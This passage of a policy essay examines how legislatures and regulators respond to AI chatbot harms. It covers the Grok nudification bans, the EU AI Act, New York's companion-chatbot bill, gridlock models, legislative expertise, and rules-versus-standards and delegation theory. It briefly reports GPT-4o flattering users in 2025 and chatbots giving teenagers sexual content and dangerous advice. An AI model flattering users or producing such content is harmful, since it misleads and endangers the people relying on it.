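Some governments acted as quickly as the company did. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reported. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, after xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced further safety measures, and Indonesia did so on 1 February. These officials didn't have to wait for a new statute. A block is a crude ruling because it removes a chatbot's harmless uses along with its harmful ones, but it gave the company a reason to negotiate.

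Investigations also began promptly. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal one on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's changes but kept the case open, saying it was working round the clock. It published another update nine months later, in October. California's attorney general and the European Commission also began investigating in January. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law.

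British ministers could change the criminal law quickly because Parliament had already passed an act in 2025 that made it an offence to create intimate images of someone without their consent. Ministers had not yet brought the offence into force, but after a scandal they announced on 12 January that they would do so that week.

The European Union did need a new prohibition, and it could add one to a bill already under consideration. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mainly to simplify it and postpone some deadlines. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This was probably faster than passing a separate bill. Belgium's digital minister supported the ban, which negotiators called the "Grok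 amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The EU adopted the package on 29 June 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December, about eleven months after the craze.

The last stage, putting the law into practice, is still under way. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it. Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on one. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports research commissioned by Green members, which found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online on the ban's first afternoon. Those ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. One afternoon is too short to judge the ban, though the sites' owners had known the date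 since July. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools.

### The AI Act and China's measures

The AI Act itself took far longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mostly by intended use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, didn't fit this scheme well, because one model can write a love letter, rank job applicants and comfort a teenager. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that added duties for developers of such models. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

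The strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and education, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready, so the amending package moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley, and to 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. A company that had spent heavily to be ready on time would have done better to wait for a postponement, and other companies may do that before the next deadline. The Act's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are machines kept its original August 2026 date.

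China's measures on human-like AI show how much faster the process can be when officials don't need a legislature's approval. Regulators published a draft in December 2025 and the final text in April 2026, and the measures took effect in July.

| Rule | Behaviour or product draws wide notice | Bill or draft | Passed or adopted | Applies | Draft to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's ban on flattering minors | April 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026, signed in October | January 2027 | 11 months |
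| EU ban on nudification | Late December 2025 | November 2025, with the ban added later | June 2026 | December 2026 | 12 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | November 2022 | April 2021, with these duties added later | May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | Before the draft | April 2021 | May 2024, amended in June 2026 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
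| China's measures on human-like AI | Before the draft | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | 7 months |

A legislature can evidently settle a narrow question about a year after taking it up. The AI Act, which was meant to settle many questions at once, took several times as long.

### The pacing problem

Technology changes faster than lawmakers can write rules for it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. At that rate, if a legislature took a year to pass a chatbot law, the product's manner would have changed several times since the bill was introduced.

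Even a law passed on time can describe the wrong thing. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) gives the example of bills in California and New York that imposed duties on AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Legislators meant to cover only the largest models, but as computing gets cheaper, many more models exceed the threshold. The AI Act had the same problem before it passed, because its first draft assumed that an AI system has a purpose its maker can state in advance.

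How much the pacing problem matters depends on what a rule describes. A threshold for computing power becomes outdated quickly, but a ban on flattering children should last longer, because the question of whether a machine may flatter a child is much the same for GPT-4o, its successors and a talking teddy bear. New York's statute contains rules of both kinds. Its twelve-hour limit on using what a child has revealed about health or personal matters is based on the assumption that memory works in a particular way and mainly serves to imitate friendship. New products could make that assumption look odd within a few years. Legislators who regulate only conduct can work more slowly than developers do, although children go without the protection in the meantime.

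### Veto players and the gridlock interval

New York has a law on chatbots' flattery and the United States as a whole does not, though both face the same products, so fast-moving technology can't explain the difference. Political scientists usually look at how many people have to agree. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defined a veto player as any person or body that must consent to a change in the law. He argued that the law becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. A New York bill needs the approval of the Assembly, the Senate and the governor. In 2026 all three wanted a chatbot law, and both chambers passed it unanimously.

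Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) turned a similar idea into a model of the US Congress. Suppose that 100 senators hold positions from 1 (leave them alone) to 100 (ban them) on how strictly the law should treat companion chatbots. Each senator compares a bill with the current law and votes for whichever is closer to their own position. A minority can block a bill by refusing to stop talking, a tactic known as the filibuster, and ending debate takes 60 votes. Overriding a president's veto takes 67. Suppose also that the president prefers loose regulation, so he vetoes anything stricter than the current law and signs anything looser.

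With the current law at 36, sixty-four senators would like it to be stricter. A bill at 50 attracts only the senators above 43, the midpoint between 36 and 50, so it gets 57 votes, too few to end debate. A bill at 40 gets 62 votes, enough to end debate but not to override the veto. Even the smallest possible step, to 37, gets only 64 votes, which is still too few to override. The law stays at 36, although nearly two-thirds of the senators want it to be stricter.

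Loosening the law is also difficult, because a minority of senators can keep the debate going. If the current law is at 55, the president would sign a bill at 50, but only 52 senators would vote for it, and ending debate takes 60. In this example, any current law between 34 and 60 is stuck. Krehbiel called such a range the gridlock interval. The lower end is the position of the senator who supplies the 67th vote for a stricter law, and the upper end is the position of the senator who supplies the 60th vote for a looser one.

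The interval shrinks when fewer people can block a bill. If the president would sign a stricter law, it runs from senator 41 to senator 60. If a bare majority could also end debate, it would shrink to senators 50 and 51, and almost any law that the middle senators disliked could be changed. New York is close to this case, because its Senate has no 60-vote rule and the governor wanted the bill.

Taken by itself, the model also predicts that Congress will act quite readily on new AI questions. The law on a new product should usually be near the bottom of the scale, because nobody has written any yet. If the current law were at 10, a bill at 50 would attract 70 votes, enough to defeat a filibuster and override a veto.

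Congress has acted quickly at least once. The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it the following month, less than a year after it was introduced. But platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process, so that duty was not yet in force when the Grok craze peaked. The act deals with what people publish and leaves open what an AI may generate.

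### AI bills in Congress

Congress has been much slower on broader AI laws. The most ambitious bipartisan attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page text with four colleagues in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft that its sponsors wanted to improve before introducing it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, such as an accident that killed or injured more than 50 people. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

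The draft concentrates on the safety of the most powerful models and on AI's effects on workers, and would do little to settle how a chatbot should talk to a child. Its most disputed provision is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how the models are used. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake".

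In September 2026, McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that the process might not be quick (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as doing little. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when a new Congress begins that day, and its sponsors will have to start again.

The model predicts movement when there is almost no law in place, yet Congress has stalled. One possible explanation is that state law already fills some of the gap. States have passed their own chatbot laws, and state officials use general consumer-protection law against AI companies, so the effective position may be closer to 36 than to 10. If so, each successful state law makes a federal one a little less urgent.

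Preemption complicates this further, because legislators have to decide who should make the rules as well as how strict they should be. A senator from California who wants strict rules might vote against a moderately strict federal bill if it overrode a stricter California law. A senator who wants light rules might support the same bill for that reason. Krehbiel's single scale can't represent both questions. The model also assumes that every popular bill gets a vote, but party leaders have limited floor time and many other demands on it.

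President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI and has brushed off concerns about its dangers, according to Levy. In the example above, his opposition to stricter rules would raise the requirement from 60 votes to 67. The higher requirement probably applies to a general AI law, though Trump did sign a narrow one, the Take It Down Act.

### Can delay prevent bad law?

Dickinson and Frazier think the worry about speed is misplaced. They argue that policymakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long, because a bad statute is hard to remove. Companies reorganise around it, and some people come to benefit from keeping it. A large state's mistake can also spread, as when California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and put potentially toxic flame retardants in homes across the country.

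If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier would have them use sunset and sunrise clauses. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays a law until a condition is met, such as an agency having the staff to enforce it. They doubt many legislators will use these clauses, since voters reward visible action. Dickinson and Frazier would prefer to let courts apply old principles such as negligence to new cases as they come up.

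The AI Act is the best example in favor of patience. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have been badly suited to ChatGPT. Waiting let the Parliament see the product first. The 2026 postponement also supports the case for sunrise clauses. If the original Act had tied the high-risk duties to the completion of technical standards, companies would not have had to wait until the last week of July to learn whether they had a deadline in August.

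New York's record is more mixed. In the four months they had the bill, legislators dropped the ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" but broadened the clause on flattery. Another change seems hard to defend. The January version forbade outputs that promote suicide, self-harm or "substantial physical harm to others". The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits harm to others, so none of its twelve clauses expressly stops a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt a classmate. FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026), an entry in a bill-tracking service, dates the last amendment to 1 June, the same week as both votes. Critics therefore had only a few days to read the final wording, though they had months to comment on the bill.

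In the Grok case, delay did real harm and brought a modest benefit. Legislators didn't need a long study to know that women object to strangers posting images that undress them. The extra months did give the EU time to write a fairly careful rule. According to Cooley, a company breaks it by offering a system intended for making such images, or a general system that lacks adequate safeguards and from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A ban drafted in the first week of January could easily have covered every image generator capable of producing a nude. But legislators could have acted both quickly and carefully if they had done this work in the summer of 2025, when the first reports were already public.

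China's experience also suggests that regulators can move quickly and still revise a rule. Its regulators finalized their draft in about four months, and in that time they dropped the disputed requirement that a human take over conversations with users at risk of suicide.

People can take a company to court quickly, but judgments take much longer. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January 2026 over fake sexual images of her, while the craze was still going on. Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts can be slow but consider this a virtue when the alternative is a lasting mistake. Their argument is persuasive when time brings new facts, such as whether teenagers who confide in a warm chatbot for a year end up with fewer friends. It is less persuasive when people know the facts but disagree about what a company may do to a child for money, because they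 will still disagree after another year, and the company will decide what to do in the meantime.

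## Do lawmakers and regulators know enough to decide?

To rule well on whether a chatbot may tell a fifteen-year-old that it cares about her, a legislature needs to know facts such as how often chatbots say this and how teenagers respond. It also needs to predict what a ban would do, including any side effects on the model's other replies. And somebody has to make a moral judgement about whether a comforting falsehood wrongs a lonely child, and how much comfort is worth giving up to avoid it.

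A legislature can rely on others for facts about how AI systems behave. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot the same question five hundred times and publish the answers, and a sceptic can repeat the test. The legislature has to make the moral judgement itself, because its members, unlike its advisers, were elected. Forecasts are harder to get than facts. Developers know the most about how a rule would affect their models, but they would also bear its cost, and a legislature that can't check their forecasts has to either trust or ignore them. A few technically trained staff would probably help most with this problem.

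### Advisers on the legislature's payroll

The US Congress once had its own office for advice on technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972. It grew to about 140 permanent staff, who brought in outside specialists for each study. In 1983 the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found very little evidence that they worked for screening job applicants. It was up to Congress to decide whether employers should be free to use them anyway, and in 1988 it banned most private employers from doing so.

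A new Republican majority closed Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. Critics had also complained that the office's reports took too long to be useful. The same majority cut House committee staff by roughly a third. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took over some of the office's work, first as a trial in 2002 and then with a dedicated science and technology team from 2019. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings and answers members' questions.

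Several European parliaments have kept offices that advise members on science and technology. In France, members of both chambers carry out the studies themselves. Britain's office employs advisers who write short briefings, and Germany's parliament contracts the work out to a research institute in Karlsruhe. A briefing helps members ask better questions but doesn't usually test the wording of a particular clause.

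State legislatures pass most American chatbot laws, and many have little help with research and drafting. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) describes Kent Roe, a farmland appraiser who also serves in South Dakota's House of Representatives for up to 40 days a year. Roughly 60 staff do the research and drafting for the whole legislature. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites counts showing that state bills on private companies' use of AI rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, count roughly 100 new state AI laws of all kinds in 2025.

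Some states study AI between legislative sessions. North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026), a staff memo for a legislative committee, lists topics from federal preemption to "AI exceeding human control". A proposed task force in Alaska would have seven members, all legislators, according to Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026).

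Roe increasingly relies on AI to manage his workload, and some federal policymakers use it too. Hawkins (2026), in *AI use surges among policymakers*, reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. This made AI as common a source as experts and web searches. Wilson (2026) asked Congress for $1 million to set up a House office that would train members and staff to use AI.

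Asking a chatbot about a chatbot bill could be the cheapest improvement available to a legislature like South Dakota's. A good model can read a draft in minutes and would probably flag that New York's twelve-hour limit stops a chatbot from remembering a peanut allergy. A legislator who does this is consulting the product he wants to regulate, so he has reason to ask models from more than one company.

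### How well informed legislators feel

Surveys of legislators mostly measure how confident they feel. YouGov questioned 108 British MPs in May 2023, and Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). An election has since replaced about half of the House of Commons, so these figures are out of date. But parliamentarians and officials who met in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025 had a similar complaint. The Welsh parliament's *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future* lists members who "do not yet understand AI well enough to legislate on it" as one of the gaps.

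The American surveys are small. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared, and heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. The people who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Among respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own expertise. In a March 2026 poll answered by 40 Ohio legislators, 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

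None of these results measures what legislators know. An undecided Ohio legislator may have thought harder about AI than a colleague with a firm view.

### Technical staff in the agencies

Agencies can hire specialists, and Britain has gone furthest in doing so. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the British science and technology ministry. The institute lists leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. But it tests models under agreements with their developers. It is not a regulator and can't fine a company or write a regulation.

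Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the legal power to demand information from developers and, where necessary, access to their models. According to an official reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked on AI safety, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. By August the office had roughly 165 staff, according to the trade publication Forkast.

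The EU AI Office was still recruiting in July 2026, when EU Careers (2026) advertised for technology specialists to build tests for general-purpose models and investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes earlier hiring delays to a rule that staff must be European citizens, pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and a shortage of European experts.

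The United States has most of the leading developers but spends much less than Britain on testing their models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The government hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has lost more than 700 positions since January 2025, according to CyberScoop.

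Members of Congress want to strengthen the federal AI security center but don't know by how much. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a June committee meeting on a bill to authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

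The center has also stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that it had been ordered to stop, which Budd (2026) does not treat as confirmed. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to the same two men. Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more influence and money. The lack of published research matters more to legislators in Albany or Sacramento, because they can't use findings the center doesn't share.

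Even well-funded government testers may not know much about how a model affects a fifteen-year-old. Governments set up their testing bodies largely out of concern about hacking, weapons and loss of control, and hired specialists in those areas. A cybersecurity specialist can find out whether a model will help someone hack a bank. But a government would need developmental psychologists and a study lasting many months to learn whether a girl sees less of her friends when a model tells her "I care about you" every night.

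### How New York borrowed its expertise

Senator Gonzalez developed S9051B with the office of the state attorney general, Letitia James, and with Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Common Sense Media is a nonprofit that reviews apps and films for parents and campaigns for child safety online.

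The attorney general's office and Common Sense Media both knew things that a senator's staff would struggle to find out alone. The attorney general's lawyers would have to enforce the law, so they could say what they would be able to prove in court. Common Sense Media had surveyed teenagers and tested chatbots, sometimes with Stanford researchers, and reported that the chatbots easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. Few part-time legislators could have done that work before a session began.

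But the bill's supporters supplied much of the evidence for it. Common Sense Media's *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet on the bill, ends with seven recommended resources for legislative staff. At least five are wholly or partly the organisation's own work, including an opinion article that its chief executive wrote with James. The other two are a list of lawsuits against OpenAI and a summary of opinion polls. A staff member who read all seven would learn a lot about how chatbots harm children but probably little about who benefits from them.

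The fact sheet also says that one in three teenagers find conversations with AI companions as satisfying as those with real friends. This is worrying if chatbots are replacing friends, but rather encouraging for teenagers who have none. A legislator can't learn from this figure which case is more common, or what would happen to either group if the chatbot became less friendly.

When the bill was introduced, James Steyer, the organisation's chief executive, said the research was clear that "no one under 18 should use unsafe AI companion chatbots". Research can show that some chatbots harm some children, but whether a seventeen-year-old should be allowed to take that risk is a moral question. A legislator who treats Steyer's statement as a research finding is letting an adviser make that moral judgement.

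The attorney general's position is different because New Yorkers elect her. Still, her office helped write a bill that lets her prohibit additional features and develop the rules on age checks. An enforcer has good reasons to want broad wording, and a legislature without lawyers who know the subject is poorly equipped to argue for narrower wording.

Legislators dropped the draft ban on the pronouns "I", "my" and "me" after the Business Council, whose members would have had to comply, objected. The legislature needed its opponents' expertise to fill gaps in what this group of advisers knew, but it had to work out for itself which of the opponents' complaints were sound.

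### Ready-made bills

A legislator can also borrow an entire bill. Interest groups write model legislation for members to introduce under their own names. In 2019 *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills and found at least 10,000 over eight years that were copied almost entirely from such models. More than 2,100 became law. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) that legislators relied more on bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative state legislators and businesses, when they had little time, staff or experience. In 2011 a Florida representative introduced an ALEC bill that still contained the sentence describing the group's mission.

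Copying bill text gives a small legislature a professional draft and gives companies similar definitions in several states. But it also spreads any mistakes in the text, along with the author's priorities. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* offers lawmakers a "light-touch, pro-innovation approach". Common Sense Media also works in several states and sponsored AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. A legislator who chooses between two such packages has often taken a moral position before reading the evidence.

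An outside author can also have a commercial motive and still produce a reasonable law. In 2019 Idaho regulated software that estimates whether a defendant would be dangerous or miss court if released before trial. Jacobson and colleagues recount that the head of the American Bail Coalition was central to drafting the bill. The coalition's members insure bail bonds and lose business when courts release people without bail. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. Legislators doubted anyone could provide that proof, so they settled for opening the software's records to the public. The final bill passed unanimously.

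Their doubts were justified, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group would be arrested again if released, and 20 of 100 in another. The software flags 30 of those 50 and 12 of those 20, or 60% in each group. It also wrongly flags 20 people in the first group and 8 in the second, so a flag is correct 60% of the time in both groups. But among defendants who would not be arrested again, the software flags 20 of 50 (40%) in the first group and 8 of 80 (10%) in the second.

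As long as the groups' rearrest rates differ, no imperfect software can equalise all three figures. A legislature that demands software "free of bias" therefore hasn't decided which figures it wants to be equal. It needs a statistician to explain that it has to choose, but the statistician has no special authority to choose for it.

Expert witnesses may also make agreement easier. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators of both parties ranked academics second among seven groups worth hearing on AI's ethical and social effects. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance had no academic witnesses and passed on party lines. Six academics supported a 2022 bill on facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. But the insurance industry fought the 2021 bill much harder than anyone fought the 2022 bill, so academic support may explain only part of the difference in the votes.

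### Judgement and engineering

Some people would say this overstates how much expertise lawmakers need. Whether a machine may pretend to love a child, for example, is a question about childhood and honesty, and engineers have no better claim to answer it than anyone else. Legislatures also make laws on assisted dying, though few of their members are doctors.

Britain's rule on embryo research is a good precedent. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee that included doctors, lawyers, a biologist and a theologian. It recommended that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. Biologists could explain that the first trace of the future spine appears at about that time, and that soon afterwards an embryo can no longer split into twins. They couldn't prove that protection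 should begin then. The committee made that judgement, but it needed the biology to turn the judgement into a rule that laboratories could follow.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that better staffing would solve the problem. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and never reaches a central authority. Dickinson concludes that neither legislatures nor agencies can gather the knowledge they would need to write fine-grained rules about AI. His argument is strong against a rule that sets the ideal amount of warmth for every teenager, but weaker against a ban on encouraging suicide, because such a ban doesn't require anyone to know much about the particular child.

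New York's clause on old personal information falls between these cases. The moral idea is easy to follow: a product shouldn't pose as an old friend. The Senate's announcement of the bill described a ban on storing and using data about well-being from "previous uses of the chatbot", but the final clause, with its limits of twelve hours and a single session, restricts only use, not storage. Its practical requirements depend on how the chatbot's memory works.

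A language model typically keeps no separate memory of a conversation. Each time the girl sends a message, the software gives the model the earlier conversation along with the new message. If she writes at breakfast that her parents are divorcing and returns to the same conversation at bedtime, that sentence is more than twelve hours old but still part of the text the model uses to reply. To be safe, the company would have to identify personal sentences, record when each one arrived and remove them as they expire. Alternatively, it could delete everything after twelve hours, including her half-finished history essay.

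To remember things between conversations, the software saves notes or searches old chats, then adds what it finds to the text the model receives. This feature most resembles a friend who remembers, and a company can switch it off for minors fairly easily. If the company also trains a later model on the girl's conversations, traces of them may remain in that model's billions of numerical settings, which carry no dates. Under the clause, it is unclear whether a model uses her information when it draws on those settings.

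The two limits make sense together. With only a limit on previous sessions, a company could avoid the rule by offering one conversation that never ends. Someone involved in the drafting had evidently thought about how companies might respond. But the clause has no safety exception, even for a girl who was suicidal the night before.

The legislature could instead have described the conduct it disliked, for example by forbidding a chatbot to bring up a child's earlier confidences unless she asks or her safety requires it. This wording would apply to any kind of memory and still let the chatbot mention the peanut allergy. It would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to judge what safety required. An engineer on the committee's staff could have explained the difference in an afternoon. The members would then have had to decide whether a girl who regrets what she said last night is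 entitled to have the chatbot forget it, even when remembering might protect her.

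## When should a legislature decide, and when should it hand the question to an agency?

A legislature that lacks the knowledge to settle a question can leave part of it open. It can write a broad word such as "flattery" into the law and let the courts decide what counts, or it can authorize an agency to write regulations. Either way, the court or agency decides later, when more may be known, but it may not share the legislature's goals.

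### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50. A judge or official works out the content of a standard afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. New York's chatbot statute contains both. The clause that stops a chatbot from using what a child confided more than twelve hours ago is a rule. The ban on flattery is a standard, because the attorney general or a court will have to decide what counts as flattery.

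Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to do the research in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because companies have to guess what it requires and courts have to work out its meaning in each dispute. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when the number of cases exceeds the extra cost of creating it divided by the saving per case. For example, if a careful definition of flattery cost New York $2 million more in research, hearings and drafting than leaving the word undefined, and saved $100 per case, it would pay for itself after 20,000 cases.

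The case for a rule grows stronger the more often somebody pays to interpret the law, for example when an auditor reads a sample of conversations or a lawyer reviews the behaviour specification. Counting prompts overstates that case. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* puts OpenAI's traffic at over a billion prompts a day, so if one prompt in a million raised a question about flattery, there would be 20,000 such questions within three weeks. But a developer can decide once what flattery means and train the model accordingly, whereas a driver has to judge a reasonable speed on every trip. The number of paid interpretations is far below a billion, though for something as common as praise it may still be high enough to justify a rule.

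Kaplow also argued that people follow a law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer that can't tell whether praise is legal may train its model to avoid all praise, or may gamble that nobody will sue. A clear definition would let the developer train its model to follow the law.

New kinds of conduct are hard to write rules for. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, few legislators could have said which features of its replies were harmful. They would have had to pay for research to learn what a few years of complaints and lawsuits might have shown them anyway. The product might also change before the rule's benefits covered its cost. If a definition cost $2 million to write and a new kind of chatbot made it obsolete after 10,000 cases, the state would have done better to leave the term undefined.

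Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. New York's twelve-hour limit is blunt because it is simple, and a longer rule could have made exceptions for allergies and emergencies. Its bluntness therefore isn't an argument for standards, although the drafters would have had to think of the exceptions in advance.

A sensible course for a new behaviour is to begin with a standard and replace it with rules as cases accumulate. If the legislature gives it the power, an agency can do this faster than a court can through precedent.

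### The standard model of delegation

An agency's specialists can fit a policy to circumstances that legislators don't understand, but the specialists may have their own aims. The policy may then differ from what the legislature wanted, a risk that the textbook chapter *Delegation* calls bureaucratic drift. Political scientists have a simple model of this trade-off.

A legislature might want chatbots to treat children with a warmth of 5, on a scale from 0 (icy) to 10 (devoted). It can write a law aimed at 5, but it doesn't know how developers and children will respond, so the result is equally likely to be 3 or 7. The difference between the aim and the result is called a shock. In the model, the legislature's loss is the square of the miss, so large misses count for much more than small ones. Here the miss is 2 either way, and the loss is 4.

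In symbols, a policy p produces the outcome p + ω, where ω is a shock with mean zero and variance V. A legislature that can't see ω does best to aim at its own target, and its expected loss is the average of ω², which is V. An agency that has studied the matter sees ω before it writes the regulation. If it learns that chatbots will come out 2 points warmer than the text implies, it aims 2 points lower and hits its target. But if the agency's target differs from the legislature's by a, the legislature loses a². Delegation is therefore better for the legislature when a² is less than V. In the example, the legislature should delegate to any agency whose target is less than 2 points from its own.

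The condition gives different results for different clauses of one statute. How long a chatbot should remember a child's confidences depends on how memory works and what children expect. Legislators knew little about either, so V is large. Whether a machine may tell a child that it loves her is mostly a moral question. Research might change some minds, but V is much smaller, so even a modest difference in aims would be a good reason for the legislature to keep the decision.

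Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet (2024) propose a related division, using a model in which policymakers are biased and disagree with one another. They would give the legislature issues on which bias is small compared with disagreement, and the executive issues on which bias is large. They would also give the executive a narrow mandate with little discretion, although people usually defend executive power as a source of flexibility. Disputes over virtual friendship seem to involve more disagreement than bias, which would favour leaving them to the legislature.

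The squared loss matters less than it appears to. If the loss were the size of the miss, it would be 2 from legislating and 1 from delegating to an agency with a target of 6, so the legislature would still delegate. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on decision-makers disliking risk. Many more depend on assuming that every policy is equally uncertain.

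That assumption is doubtful for chatbots. The effect of a ban on unprompted emotional questions is easier to predict than the effect of a duty to be "appropriately warm," which could produce almost any result. If a set of blunt bans reliably produced a warmth of 4, the legislature would lose only 1, the same as it would by delegating to an agency that wanted 6. This helps make sense of New York's long list of prohibitions, since legislators with few experts may accept a result that is somewhat too cold because they can be fairly sure of getting it.

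### Judging an agency's aims

The model implies that a legislature should pick the agency whose aims are closest to its own, which political scientists call the ally principle. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, point out many historical exceptions.

Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, shows how an exception can arise inside the agency. In her model a civil servant drafts the policy, and changing it takes the boss time and effort. Suppose the legislature and the boss both want a warmth of 5, the civil servant wants 8, and the boss will accept a draft that is 2 points off. The civil servant writes 7, and the boss accepts it. If the boss wanted 3, the civil servant would write 5, which is what the legislature wanted. A legislature that expects the civil servant to lean one way can therefore gain from a boss who leans the other way.

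A legislature may not know what an agency wants, and this uncertainty raises the expected loss from delegating even when the legislature's average guess stays the same. Suppose the legislature wants 5, thinks the agency is equally likely to want 5 or 7, and measures loss as the square of the gap between them. The expected gap is 1, but the expected loss is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2. If the legislature knew the agency wanted 6, the gap would still be 1, but the loss would be only 1.

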